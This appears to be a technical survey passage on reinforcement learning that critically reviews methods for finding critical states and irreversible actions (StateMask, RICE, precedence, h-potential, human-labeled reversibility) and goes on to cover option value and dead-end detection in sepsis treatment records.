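Choosing states at random is a slow way to find where an agent can act randomly without lowering its return. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second neural network, the mask, to find these states. In each state, the mask either lets the agent act or replaces its chosen action with a different, random one. The mask is trained to keep the agent's expected return unchanged. After training, a state is considered important if the mask is likely to let the agent act there. The method requires the agent's observations and chosen actions, but not its value estimates or access to the inside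 of its policy network.

The mask minimizes the difference between two expected returns:

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

Here η is the expected return. On its own, this objective has a useless solution, because a mask that never acts makes the difference zero. Cheng and colleagues therefore require the mask to act on at least a certain share of steps, which they implement in training as a small reward for masking. They set that reward to zero in five of their ten games. The mask probably still acted on some steps in those games, because the network starts out masking some of the time, and training would not discourage this in states where masking does not affect the return.

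Masking changed the agent's return by 5.2% on average over the ten games, and by 15% in the worst case, the card game DouDizhu. The choice of protected states was mostly sensible. In Pong, the mask protected the moments when the ball approached the agent's paddle. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build an army. In a game that the agent won, the mask protected the opening moves but not the last few. By then the opponent's army was gone, and the agent's units would destroy the enemy base without orders.

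Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with other methods by randomizing the agent's actions on the 10% of steps that each method rated most important. In Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 85 percentage points with StateMask and by 36 with best minus average. In the board game Breakthrough, the drop was 89 points with StateMask and at most 19 with any other method. But in a simulated penalty shootout, StateMask and best minus average tied at 28 points.

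Another baseline, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to HIGHLIGHTS and to Huang and colleagues, was weaker than that description suggests. It ranks states by their value V(s), while the original methods use the differences between action values, so its drop of 0.4 points in Pong is not evidence against those methods. The whole comparison also can't reveal important states with low scores.

Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that if an episode contains both good and bad decisions, the mask might randomize one of each, and the gain from replacing the bad decision could cancel the loss from replacing the good one. The return would then stay the same, and both decisions would look unimportant.

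### Restarting training from critical states

A later method, *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), uses a simpler mask to help agents that have stopped improving. It assumes that a random action is never better on average than following the agent's policy. Masking then cannot raise the average return, so RICE trains the mask to maximize the masked agent's return. A mask that never acts would again be a perfect solution, so RICE adds a bonus, α, for every masked step. This version identified critical states about as well as the original and took 16.8% less time to train.

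The bonus has to be small compared with the rewards in the task. Suppose masking always forces a different action, as in StateMask, so that a masked agent in the corridor of the one-way-door task can only wait. With a bonus of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going to the left exit is worth 9, so the best mask would keep the agent in the corridor forever. Cheng and colleagues used bonuses between 0.0001 and 0.01 and found that the exact size made little difference.

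The assumption about random actions is more of a concern because it fails where the agent makes a serious mistake. If an agent always mistakenly turns right at the junction, random actions there raise its return. The RICE mask would randomize the agent's actions at the junction and rate it as unimportant. The original StateMask would probably not randomize them, because it is designed to avoid gains in return as well as losses. In the StateMask experiments, Cheng and colleagues had found that maximizing the masked agent's return gave less accurate results for poorly trained agents. This matters for RICE because its purpose is to correct an agent's mistakes.

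Once the mask is ready, RICE continues the agent's training:

1. With probability p, run the original agent for one episode, use the mask to find the most critical state in it, and start the next training episode from that state. Otherwise, start from the usual beginning.
2. Let the agent play on from there, with a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
3. Update the policy and repeat.

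Training worked best when the probability p of starting an episode at a critical state was 0.25 or 0.5, and poorly when every episode started at one or none did. Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor results from using only critical states to overfitting, in which the agent gets better at those situations and worse at the rest of the task.

They compared RICE with ordinary continued training and with a version of RICE that restarts from randomly chosen states. The comparison with random states is the more informative one, because it shows whether finding the critical states was worth the effort:

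| Task | Before | Ordinary training | RICE from random states | RICE from critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defense | −23.6 | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Evading a malware detector | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |

Critical states helped clearly in driving and network defense. In Hopper the advantage over random states was smaller than the variation between runs.

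RICE can help only if the original agent already visits most of the states that a good agent would, because it can't restart from states the agent has never reached. It may also waste training on critical states that the agent already handles well. If the agent always brakes in time for a stopped car, practicing that moment again will teach it little.

### Predicting the return from recorded episodes

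Without a simulator, researchers can still look for the moments that best predict how an episode ends. In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the final reward from the states and actions in a recorded episode. A neural network first summarizes each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have related outputs, then turns each summary into a number, using similarities between steps and between whole episodes. The model adds up these numbers with a separate weight for each time step, and the weights serve as measures of importance.

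In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so they can show that the 50th step tends to matter but not that it mattered in a particular game. To explain a single game, EDGE also picks out the steps most closely correlated with the generally important ones and treats them all as jointly important. A step can therefore count as important merely because it resembles another. EDGE also seems to work poorly in long games. In the StateMask comparison on DouDizhu, randomizing the steps EDGE rated highest lowered the agent's win rate by only 0.25 points, compared with 30 points for the steps StateMask rated highest.

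Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, went further and did not use the agent's actions. In their Deep State Identifier, one network predicts the return from video frames and another marks the critical frames. The marked frames must be enough to predict the return, they should be as few as possible, and the remaining frames should be useless for predicting it. With only the first requirement, the system marked every frame.

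Liu and colleagues tested the system in a maze where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The system gave high scores to the moments just before and after the agent picked up the key or unlocked the door. Opening an ordinary door scored 81 out of 100 if the agent already had the key and 67 if it did not, so the system had learned some of the order in which the task has to be done.

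But a state can predict the return without the decision made there having caused it. In recordings of the one-way-door task by an agent that sometimes turns right, every episode passes through the junction, so a picture of the junction doesn't help predict the final reward. A picture of the back room predicts with certainty that the reward will be 4. A system given only pictures would mark the back room, where the choice makes no difference, and ignore the junction, where the agent gave up the better reward. EDGE is also given the actions, so it could pick out the right turn at the junction, but the back room would predict the reward equally well.

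In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the system to tell two maze agents apart instead of predicting the return. Both agents reached the ball, but one always went into the wrong room after picking up the key. The system gave its highest scores to the states inside that room. Those states were the clearest sign of which agent was playing, but the agent's mistake was entering the room.

Predictive states can still be the ones where decisions matter. In 200-step episodes of Pong, disrupting the agent's actions in the 30 highest-scoring states lowered its win rate by 78 points, compared with about 55 for 30 random states. The random result shows that Pong agents are easy to disrupt, so a large drop is not impressive in itself. When Liu and colleagues tested the system on agents it had not seen in training, it did worse than random selection. For an agent trained with a different random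 seed, for instance, the drop was 31 points, against 63 for random states. Training the system on recordings of several agents fixed this and raised the drop to 85 points. When trained on only one agent, the system had apparently learned that agent's habits as well as the structure of the game.

### Cost, access and blind spots

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
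| True criticality | A simulator that can replay a moment | Many simulated futures for each moment | Mistakes the agent already makes |
| Safety margins | The agent's values or probabilities, and a simulator beforehand | About a week of simulation for two games, then almost nothing | Little, but a poor proxy makes safe moments look dangerous |
| Default actions | A simulator, a test for success and a sensible default | Many complete runs | States the runs never reach |
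| StateMask and RICE | A simulator and the agent's chosen actions | Training a second network for each agent | Good and bad decisions that cancel out; for RICE, serious mistakes |
| EDGE | Recorded states, actions and rewards | Training a predictor | Choices that never vary in the recordings |
| Deep State Identifier | Recorded video and returns | Training two networks | Decisions that leave no visible trace until later |

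How long a mask takes to train depends heavily on the task. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs for 20,000 steps in Pong and 80 million in StarCraft II. *MAGIC-MASK*, which extends StateMask to groups of agents, lists computational demands and limited exploration among its drawbacks.

Decisions that matter only jointly are difficult for all of these methods. Suppose a driver approaching an obstacle has two chances to brake and will crash only after missing both. If the driver normally brakes at the first chance, missing it does no harm, because there is still the second. Missing the second does no harm either, because the car has already slowed down. A test that changes one action at a time along the usual route would identify neither decision as important.

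True criticality detects the danger only if the run of random actions is long enough to cover both chances to brake. Pouget and colleagues' method can detect it with fewer changes because it replaces decisions in random combinations. In some runs, the driver will miss the first chance and reach the second at full speed, which would normally never happen. Those runs will show that braking at the second chance is essential.

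StateMask would have to keep the agent's action at one of the two chances to brake but could randomize it at the other. Either choice keeps the return the same, so one chance would look critical and the other irrelevant, depending on randomness in training. The methods that use recordings might identify neither, because the recordings contain no crashes if the driver always brakes at the first chance.

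## How can an agent learn which actions can be undone?

An agent can lose as much reward from a long detour as from a locked door, so measuring lost reward does not show whether it can go back and choose again. Trying an action to see if it can be undone is risky, because the agent may be stuck by the time it finds out. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of irreversibility in recordings of what agents did, and most of their methods ignore the reward.

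### Degrees of reversibility

Grinsztajn and colleagues define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of getting back to the state in which the agent took it. With a limit of K further steps, it is

φ_K(s,a) = max over π of P(the agent reaches s again within K steps | it took a in s)

Removing the limit gives φ(s,a), the probability of ever returning to s. The Sokoban push that takes at least 17 moves to reverse has φ₁₆ = 0 and φ₁₇ = 1. When chance plays a part, the values can lie between 0 and 1. If a robot puts down a ball and it rolls permanently out of reach 30% of the time, the degree of reversibility is at most 0.7, however skilled the robot is.

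Both definitions assume the best possible policy for returning to s, which is usually unknown. Recordings cover only what one agent does, so Grinsztajn and colleagues also define a policy-dependent version, φ_π(s,a). This is the probability that the agent returns to s if it takes action a and then follows its policy π. It never exceeds φ(s,a) and can be far lower, because the agent may have no reason to return.

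Undoing an action means returning to the whole state the agent was in before it, so whether an action can be undone depends on what the state includes. If the state includes a clock, no action can be undone.

### Learning the order of events

If two situations always occur in the same order, something irreversible probably happens between them. Ferret illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball. When a glass falls off a table and shatters, the intact glass always comes before the broken one. A rubber ball bounces back up, so in a recording it is on the floor before it is at table height about as often as after.

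Grinsztajn and colleagues turn this into a measure called precedence. For two states s and s′, the precedence ψ(s,s′) is the probability that s′ comes after s, given that both occur in an episode. They estimate it as follows:

1. Record an agent's observations as it acts.
2. Pick two observations from the same episode, no further apart than a fixed number of steps.
3. Shuffle them and train a neural network to predict which came first. The recording contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything.
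4. Give the trained network the observations from just before and just after an action. If its confidence that the first preceded the second is above a chosen threshold, treat the action as irreversible.

Step 2 limits how far apart events can be because distant events tend to be either trivial or impossible to order. The network treats similar observations alike, so the method also works in continuous tasks, where an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state.

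An agent can use the network's output in two ways. In reversibility-aware exploration, the agent receives a fixed penalty for every action that the network marks as irreversible, but it can still take the action if the reward outweighs the penalty. In reversibility-aware control, a filter rejects such actions, and the agent draws another until one passes. The filter has to work before the agent acts, when there is no second observation to compare, so it uses another network that estimates the first network's output from the current state and the proposed action.

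### What the order of events can prove

Suppose that action a leads from s to s′. Grinsztajn and colleagues call the probability that s comes after s′ the action's empirical reversibility, averaged over the possible next states if chance plays a part:

φ̄_π(s,a) = E[ψ_π(s′,s)]

They proved that this score is at least half the policy's true reversibility:

φ̄_π(s,a) ≥ φ_π(s,a) / 2

The factor of one half comes from agents that go back and forth. An agent that keeps alternating between s and s′ always returns, so φ_π is 1. But each state comes after the other about equally often, so the score is only about 0.5.

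By the theorem, if an action scores 0.05, the agent returns at most 10% of the time, but a high score does not show that the agent is likely to return. Suppose that every episode starts at the foot of a climbing wall, and that the agent reaches the top in 1% of episodes and rarely jumps back down. In nearly all episodes that include both places, the top comes after the foot, so jumping down scores close to 1, although the agent would get back up only 1% of the time.

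A low score also applies only to the policy that produced the recordings. To draw conclusions about every policy, Grinsztajn and colleagues assume that in every state the agent takes each action with a probability above some number ρ. If an action can be undone in K steps, the agent will sometimes make the right K moves by chance, so the score must be at least ρᴷ/2. A lower score proves that the action can't be undone in K steps.

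This bound shrinks very quickly. For a policy that chooses among four moves at random, ρ is about 1/4:

| Steps needed to undo the action | Lowest score the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.0005 |
| 17 | 0.00000000003 |

For the 17-move Sokoban push, the theorem guarantees a score of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If the agent explores on 10% of its steps, it takes some moves with a probability of only 0.025, which lowers the guarantee to about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. Both figures are too small to distinguish from zero with a network trained on a realistic number of episodes. The true score may be much higher, because the bound counts only one exact sequence of moves back. But in practice a low score shows only that the agent seldom undoes the action, which may still be reversible.

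### A forward-only agent in the one-way-door task

The one-way-door task shows how this can go wrong. The table compares an agent that acts at random with one that always walks forward and leaves by the left exit.

| Action | Degree of reversibility | Random agent's chance of returning | Random agent's score | Forward-only agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: forward | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
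| Junction: back | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Junction: right, through the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | No data |

In the forward-only agent's recordings, the corridor always comes before the junction, so the step between them gets the same score as shattering a glass, even though the agent could undo it with a single move. The score is accurate for this agent, because it never goes back. But someone using the score to learn about the task would conclude that the corridor ends in a one-way door, and would learn nothing about the task's actual one-way door, which the agent never opens.

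Random behavior reduces the problem but does not remove it. At the junction, two of the random agent's three actions end its chance of returning to the corridor, so the forward step scores 0.25. A filter that rejected every action scoring below 0.4 would block this step, so the agent would never leave the corridor.

Training may make the error worse. As an agent improves, it retraces its steps less often, so its recordings contain fewer examples of it undoing mistakes.

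### Experiments with precedence

In the pole-balancing task, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Once the pole tilts too far, no movement of the cart can bring it back. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the task's reward and trained an agent only to avoid irreversible transitions, and the agent still learned to balance the pole.

They then tested the filter on a version of the task that lasted up to 50,000 steps instead of the usual 200. With the filter's threshold set to 0.4, a policy that proposed actions at random kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps. Two standard agents were trained with the reward. DQN, which learns action values with a neural network, reached 1,152 steps, and a variant called M-DQN reached 2,801.

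This task suits the method unusually well because it consists almost entirely of avoiding irreversible actions. Ferret writes that the filter can guarantee safe behavior from the first step if the threshold is well chosen. This guarantee also requires a network already trained on earlier recordings, which must include some where the pole fell so that the network can learn what a fall looks like.

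The Turf grid tested whether an agent would avoid damage that nobody had told it to avoid. The agent had to cross a field to reach a goal. If it left the path, the grass under it turned brown permanently, but the task didn't penalize this. An ordinary agent tended to take the shortest route and spoiled some of the grass, while an agent penalized for irreversible actions kept to the path.

Sokoban is harder because irreversible actions are rare and sometimes necessary. Ferret reports that about 1% of actions are irreversible, while many others look irreversible because undoing them takes several more moves. A network that wrongly flagged 5% of the reversible actions would raise about five false alarms for every irreversible action.

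Grinsztajn and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 levels, with a new level in each episode. When they added the penalty to IMPALA, a standard learning method, the agent got stuck less often and scored higher. It solved virtually all the levels, about half of which require irreversible pushes, so the penalty evidently did not stop it from making those pushes. The estimates were therefore good enough to guide learning, which is easier than classifying each push correctly.

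### A learned arrow of time

An earlier method gives each state a single number that tends to rise as time passes. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, call this number the h-potential. One version of their method chooses h to maximize

E[h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t)] − λ E[(h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t))²]

The first term rewards increases in h from one step to the next, and the second penalizes all changes, so h does not grow without limit. The weight λ sets the balance between them. If the agent moves between two states equally often in both directions, the increases and decreases cancel, so both states get the same potential. If it only moves one way, the potential rises in that direction.

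In the one-way-door task with a random agent and λ = 1/2, going through the door raises the potential by 1. The step from the corridor to the junction raises it by 0.5, because the agent takes that step three times for every time it comes back. Like precedence, the h-potential therefore makes a reversible step look partly irreversible if the agent does not often undo it.

Rahaman and colleagues illustrate this problem with kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of a kintsugi master at work, broken vases come before whole ones, so a potential learned from them would run backward. They instead use recordings of a random policy, which cannot repair pottery. They acknowledge that random actions do not explore complex tasks well.

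One of their tests used a grid of 49 cells in which a vase disappeared when the agent walked into it. The potential stayed level while the agent moved around, but rose by about the same amount each time the agent broke a vase, so breaking a hundred vases raised it about a hundred times as much as breaking one. Precedence can't measure the amount of damage because it is the network's estimate of the probability that one state came first, which can't exceed 1. In Sokoban, the potential rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

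When the researchers added random noise to the observations in the vase task, the jumps remained clearly visible. When they added a clock instead, the potential also rose at a constant rate with the clock, though most of the jumps were still visible. A network trained to order observations would presumably track the clock too, since reading it is the easiest way to tell which observation came first.

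The method also needs a task in which random behavior drifts in some direction. On a billiard table without friction or pockets, a recording of a moving ball looks equally plausible forward and backward, so the potential is the same everywhere. Rahaman and colleagues confirmed this with Mountain Car, where a weak car has to get out of a valley. With friction, the potential was highest for a car standing still at the bottom, but it was almost constant when they removed the friction.

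But a car at the bottom of the valley can still get out, and the usual task is to drive it out by rocking back and forth to build up speed. The high potential there means only that random actions tend to bring the car down and seldom get it out. Equal potentials are not conclusive either, since two states can have the same potential even if there is no route between them.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to predict how an action changes the state in a single step and another to predict the change back to the previous state. It compares how well the two predictions fit to detect situations unlike those in the training data. The backward model receives the action the agent took, not one that would undo it, so its accuracy shows whether the previous state can be inferred, not whether the agent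 could return to it.

*Learning State Representations via Retracing in Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses sudden changes in the agent's value estimates as a sign of irreversible transitions. This method would miss permanent changes that do not affect the reward, such as a broken vase in a task that has no penalty for breaking it.

### Finding the first irreversible state

A person who knows the task can often tell quickly whether an agent is stuck, for instance because a robot arm has knocked an object off the table. Asking them about every state would take too long. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) label a whole episode with only a few questions.

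They classify states instead of actions. A state is reversible if the agent can still get from there back to where episodes start. If the agent can get back from a late state in an episode, it can also get back from every earlier one, by going through the late state. Every episode therefore consists of a reversible part followed by an irreversible part, and either can be labeled in full once the boundary is known. The method finds the first irreversible state by binary search:

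1. Ask a person whether the middle state of the episode is reversible.
2. If it is, search the second half. If it is not, search the first half.
3. Repeat until only one possible boundary is left.

Labeling the states in a 500-step episode takes about nine questions. In a maze with trenches that the agent could fall into but not leave, Xie and colleagues labeled 200,000 states with 3,260 questions, or about eight per episode.

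The labels train a network to recognize irreversible states. When the network estimates a probability above 50% that the agent is stuck, the agent asks a person to reset the task, so nobody has to watch the agent all the time. The agent also learns to avoid these states, because each one gives a reward slightly below the task's minimum.

In two simulated robot tasks, moving a mug and inserting a peg, the agent asked for about 80 and 124 resets in 3 million steps of training. An agent that used Grinsztajn and colleagues' precedence network to decide when to ask needed far more. The labeled method had one advantage in this comparison, because it learned from about 1,000 human answers in the mug task and 2,100 in the peg task, while the precedence network had none.

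The agent again performed well without an accurate picture of the task. In the maze, the network correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible, but it marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places from which the agent could have returned. Xie and colleagues point out that this helped the agent by leaving it less of the maze to explore. The same markings would mislead someone trying to find the places from which the agent really couldn't return.

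The method also assumes that the best policy never needs to do anything irreversible. In a deterministic task, the reduced reward makes every action that leads to an irreversible state worse than every action that does not, so the method is unsuitable for Sokoban levels that require an irreversible push. Marking a single boundary is also a problem in the vase task. Every state after the first vase breaks is irreversible, so breaking a second vase does not change how the state is marked.

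### Counting returns and undoing mistakes

The most direct way to estimate reversibility is to count how often the agent comes back. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, keep an estimate Φ(s,a) for each action in each state. After the agent takes action a in state s, the program waits up to K steps. It sets y = 1 if the agent returns to s in that time and y = 0 if it does not, and then updates the estimate:

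Φ(s,a) ← (1 − α)Φ(s,a) + αy

With α = 0.01 and an initial estimate of 0.1, one return raises the estimate to 0.109. If the agent's behavior stays the same, the estimate approaches the agent's probability of returning within K steps. Each action then reduces the agent's reward by λ(1 − Φ), so the penalty is larger for actions the agent seldom reverses.

The second part of the method is a rollback. If an action turns out much worse than the agent's value estimate predicted, the program puts the agent back in its previous state.

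Sorstkins and colleagues criticize precedence because it picks up the habits of the agent that made the recordings, uses a fixed time window and applies one threshold everywhere. Their own estimate gives each action a separate penalty, but it still depends on the agent's habits and uses a fixed window, K. With K = 2, the forward-only agent in the one-way-door task would again make the step out of the corridor look irreversible.

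They tested the method on two small tasks. In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and each fall costs 100 points and sends it back to the start. In Taxi, the agent collects and delivers a passenger, and each illegal pickup or drop-off costs 10 points. The table shows averages per episode:

| Agent | Cliff: reward | Cliff: falls | Taxi: reward | Taxi: illegal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
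| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.21 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.38 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

All of the improvement came from the rollback. The reversibility penalty made the ordinary agent slightly worse and did not help when added to the rollback.

These tasks are a poor test of the estimate because mistakes in them are not permanent. An agent that falls off the cliff can walk back from the start, and an illegal pickup changes only the score. An agent making steady progress toward the goal, however, does not return to earlier positions, so the penalty discourages useful moves.

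The agents may also have had too little time to learn. They took about 180 steps per episode to cross a grid that can be crossed in 13, which suggests that each episode started with an untrained agent. If so, the reversibility estimates would hardly have changed from their initial values.

The rollback results are also less impressive than they look. In Cliff Walking, the full method took 183 steps per episode and ordinary Q-learning took 181, so the agent did not reach the goal any faster. The reward figures are consistent only if a move that the program undoes carries no penalty, so the gain comes almost entirely from canceled penalties. In Taxi, the program undid 111.5 actions per episode, which is about how many illegal actions the ordinary agent took, so the agent with rollback apparently still attempted illegal actions as often as the ordinary one.

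Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that a rollback also needs a way to restore the previous state. That can be hard outside a simulator, where an irreversible mistake would do the most damage.

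## Which irreversible actions matter?

An agent that knew exactly which actions it could undo would still have to decide which irreversible actions matter. In the one-way-door task, four actions are irreversible, but only one is a mistake.

### A limit on the cost of a reversible action

In a task with no chance and no penalties, a quick way back limits what an action can cost. If the agent can undo the action in k further steps, the whole detour takes k + 1 steps, so under perfect play the loss is at most

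V(s) − Q(s,a) ≤ (1 − γᵏ⁺¹) V(s)

Going back from the junction to the corridor, where k = 1, loses exactly this much, 1.9, because the agent can do nothing better in the corridor than return to the junction.

The limit is looser if chance can prevent the return. With a 70% chance of getting back in one further step, the action can lose up to 1 − 0.7 × 0.81 = 43% of the state's value. With penalties, the limit may not hold at all. If the agent received a penalty of 5 each time it entered the junction from the corridor, going back would be worth 0.9 × (9 − 5) = 3.6. Entering the corridor would then be as bad as going through the one-way door, even though the agent can undo it with a single move. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an article about strategy for social movements, avoids this problem by defining reversibility as the inverse of the cost of returning.

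The converse does not hold, because an irreversible action may cost nothing, like either exit of the back room.

A large loss of value puts a minimum on the number of steps needed to undo an action. Going through the door loses 64% of the junction's value, so undoing it must take at least nine further steps. But we can't tell from the loss alone whether the way back is long or doesn't exist. We can be sure an action is permanent only if it loses all of the state's value.

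### The value of keeping a choice open

Irreversible actions matter more when the agent will soon know more than it does now. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, and can't change its mind afterwards. Each has an expected value of 5. If the agent instead waits one step, learns how the gamble would turn out, and then chooses, it will get 10 half the time and 5 otherwise. That averages 7.5, which is worth 6.75 now with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

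| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Take the sure reward or the gamble now | 5 |
| Wait one step but learn nothing | 4.5 |
| Wait one step, learn the result, then choose | 6.75 |
| Take the gamble now and switch to the sure reward one step later if it pays 0 | 7.25 |

Waiting helps only if the agent learns something from it. If the agent can back out of the gamble, as in the last row, it has no reason to wait.

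Economists study the same problem in decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. The OECD describes quasi-option value, which it credits to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974), as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the net value of keeping the option open, another common measure. In the example, learning the result raises the value of waiting from 4.5 to 6.75, so the quasi-option value is 2.25. The net value is 1.75, because the agent could have had 5 immediately. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) points out that the rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs does not properly account for the value of waiting.

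An agent that practices this task many times will learn that waiting is worth 6.75, because the gamble's outcome varies between episodes. Its action values will then include the option value, so measures of value spread will reflect it.

### Uncertainty about the reward

The agent's action values do not include this benefit if the uncertainty is about the reward function itself. A designer may doubt that the reward describes what people want, but the agent is trained on the same reward function in every episode, so it never finds that it needed an option it had given up.

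In the one-way-door task, suppose the designer thinks the original and swapped payoffs are equally likely, and will tell the agent after its next step which version is correct. An agent trained on the average payoffs would learn that every exit has a payoff of 7. At the junction, it would value the left exit at 7, the door at 6.3 and going back at 5.67. But an agent that goes back will learn the true payoffs while it is in the corridor, and can return to the junction to use them. The junction will then be worth 10 in the original version and 9 in the swapped one, so going back is worth 0.81 × 9.5 = 7.7 on average, which makes it the best action even though the trained agent ranks it last.

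Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, proved a general version of this result. Until the agent learns the true reward, it should balance the average reward against its ability to pursue whichever reward turns out to be correct. If it has a fixed probability p of learning the true reward at each step, it should act like an ordinary agent with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ and the reward

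R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V_R(s)]

Here R is one of the possible reward functions, V_R(s) is the value of state s under perfect play for R, and the averages are over all possible reward functions. If the agent will never learn the true reward, p is zero and only the average reward matters. In the one-way-door task, going back is better than leaving by the left exit only if p is above about 41%.

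Uncertainty about the goal doesn't always make an agent more cautious. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024) studied small simulated tasks in which a robot helps a person whose goal changes. Irreversible actions in these tasks permanently remove routes. When the person acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal changed more often. One possible reason is that information about a goal is less useful if the goal will soon change again.

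### Dead-ends

In medicine, asking whether a patient can return to an earlier state is rarely useful, because a patient's condition never repeats exactly. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) ask instead whether the patient can still recover. They define a dead-end as a state from which a bad final outcome is certain, whatever the agent does.

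To find dead-ends, they used a separate reward that is −1 when an episode ends badly and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The return is therefore −1 for an episode that ends badly and 0 for one that ends well. If all later actions are optimal, the action value Q_D(s,a) is minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after action a. Suppose a treatment leads to a dead-end 30% of the time, and otherwise the patient has a 10% risk of dying even with the best care. The lowest achievable risk is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so Q_D is −0.37.

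In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every action, so the value spread is zero. The critical decision comes earlier, while some action can still prevent the bad outcome.

Fatemi and colleagues also give a rule that limits how often a policy should choose a risky action:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a)

An agent may choose the treatment in the example at most 63% of the time, and it may never choose one that is certain to end badly. The rule is fairly permissive. If a treatment has a 50% risk of death, the agent could still choose it half the time, which alone would give the patient a 25% chance of dying. The rule can also be impossible to follow. If the only two treatments each have a 60% risk, the agent may choose each at most 40% of the time, which leaves 20% of cases with no permitted treatment.

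### Dead-ends in the treatment of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its treatment can also cause harm. Fatemi and colleagues looked for dead-ends in the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They described each patient's condition every four hours with 44 measurements. They grouped the treatments into 25 combinations, each pairing one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

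One neural network estimated the risk of death after each treatment, and another the chance of recovery. The second network would be redundant if the estimates were perfect, but it served as a check on the first. A patient's state received a red flag if the median treatment had an estimated risk of death of at least 25% and an estimated chance of recovery of at most 75%. This condition is much weaker than the definition of a dead-end, where even the best treatment is certain to fail. Fatemi and colleagues used the median because the records contained too little data to trust the most extreme estimates.

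They tested the networks on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived:

| Red flags | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment flagged 24 hours before the end of the record | More than 12% | 0.6% |
| State flagged as a dead-end 48 hours before the end | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Flag lasting more than eight hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Even the low rates among survivors add up to a sizable share of the flagged patients, because survivors outnumbered deaths by more than nine to one. If the 48-hour rates apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived, so roughly 40% of the patients in supposed dead-ends survived. Long-lasting flags were more reliable, identifying about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived.

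Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give earlier warnings. Their networks estimate the distribution of returns after each treatment, and they score the treatment by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. If the estimates were perfect, this would mainly make the method more cautious. The only outcomes are death and survival, so a treatment with a 4% risk of death has a 40% risk among its worst 10% of outcomes, and one with a 5% risk has a 50% risk. Treatments stay in the same order until the risk reaches 10%, and from there they all score 100%. Any improvement in telling patients apart must therefore come from better estimates.

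Killian and colleagues tested the method on hourly records of 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died. They also added a training penalty that discourages overly optimistic estimates for treatments missing from the records. The table shows how often each version gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Estimate | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
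|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 66.3% | 76.9% |
| Worst outcomes | 77.4% | 79.1% |

Either change alone produced most of the improvement. The new method also gave its first warning about 10 hours earlier on average. But the warnings came earlier by a similar amount for patients who survived, so part of the gain probably comes from the method giving warnings more readily.

### What treatment records show about cause

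A treatment that often precedes death may have caused it, or doctors may have given it because the patient was already getting worse. In Fatemi and colleagues' data, the estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, around the time doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The researchers suggest that these treatments may have contributed to the decline and that safer ones were available. The same pattern would appear if doctors were responding to a decline they had noticed, perhaps from signs not among the 44 measurements.

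Fatemi and colleagues argue that survivors and non-survivors were not inherently different, citing their similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard severity measure before the first flag. This is weak evidence because the comparison includes only flagged patients and aligns them at the moment their estimates crossed the same threshold. Their estimates would be similar just before that moment even if the patients differed in ways the networks could not detect.

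The records also mark the last entry for a patient who died as the moment of death, even when the patient died hours or days later. This includes cases where doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors tend to stop treating patients with certain readings, those readings will predict death whether or not further treatment could have saved the patients.

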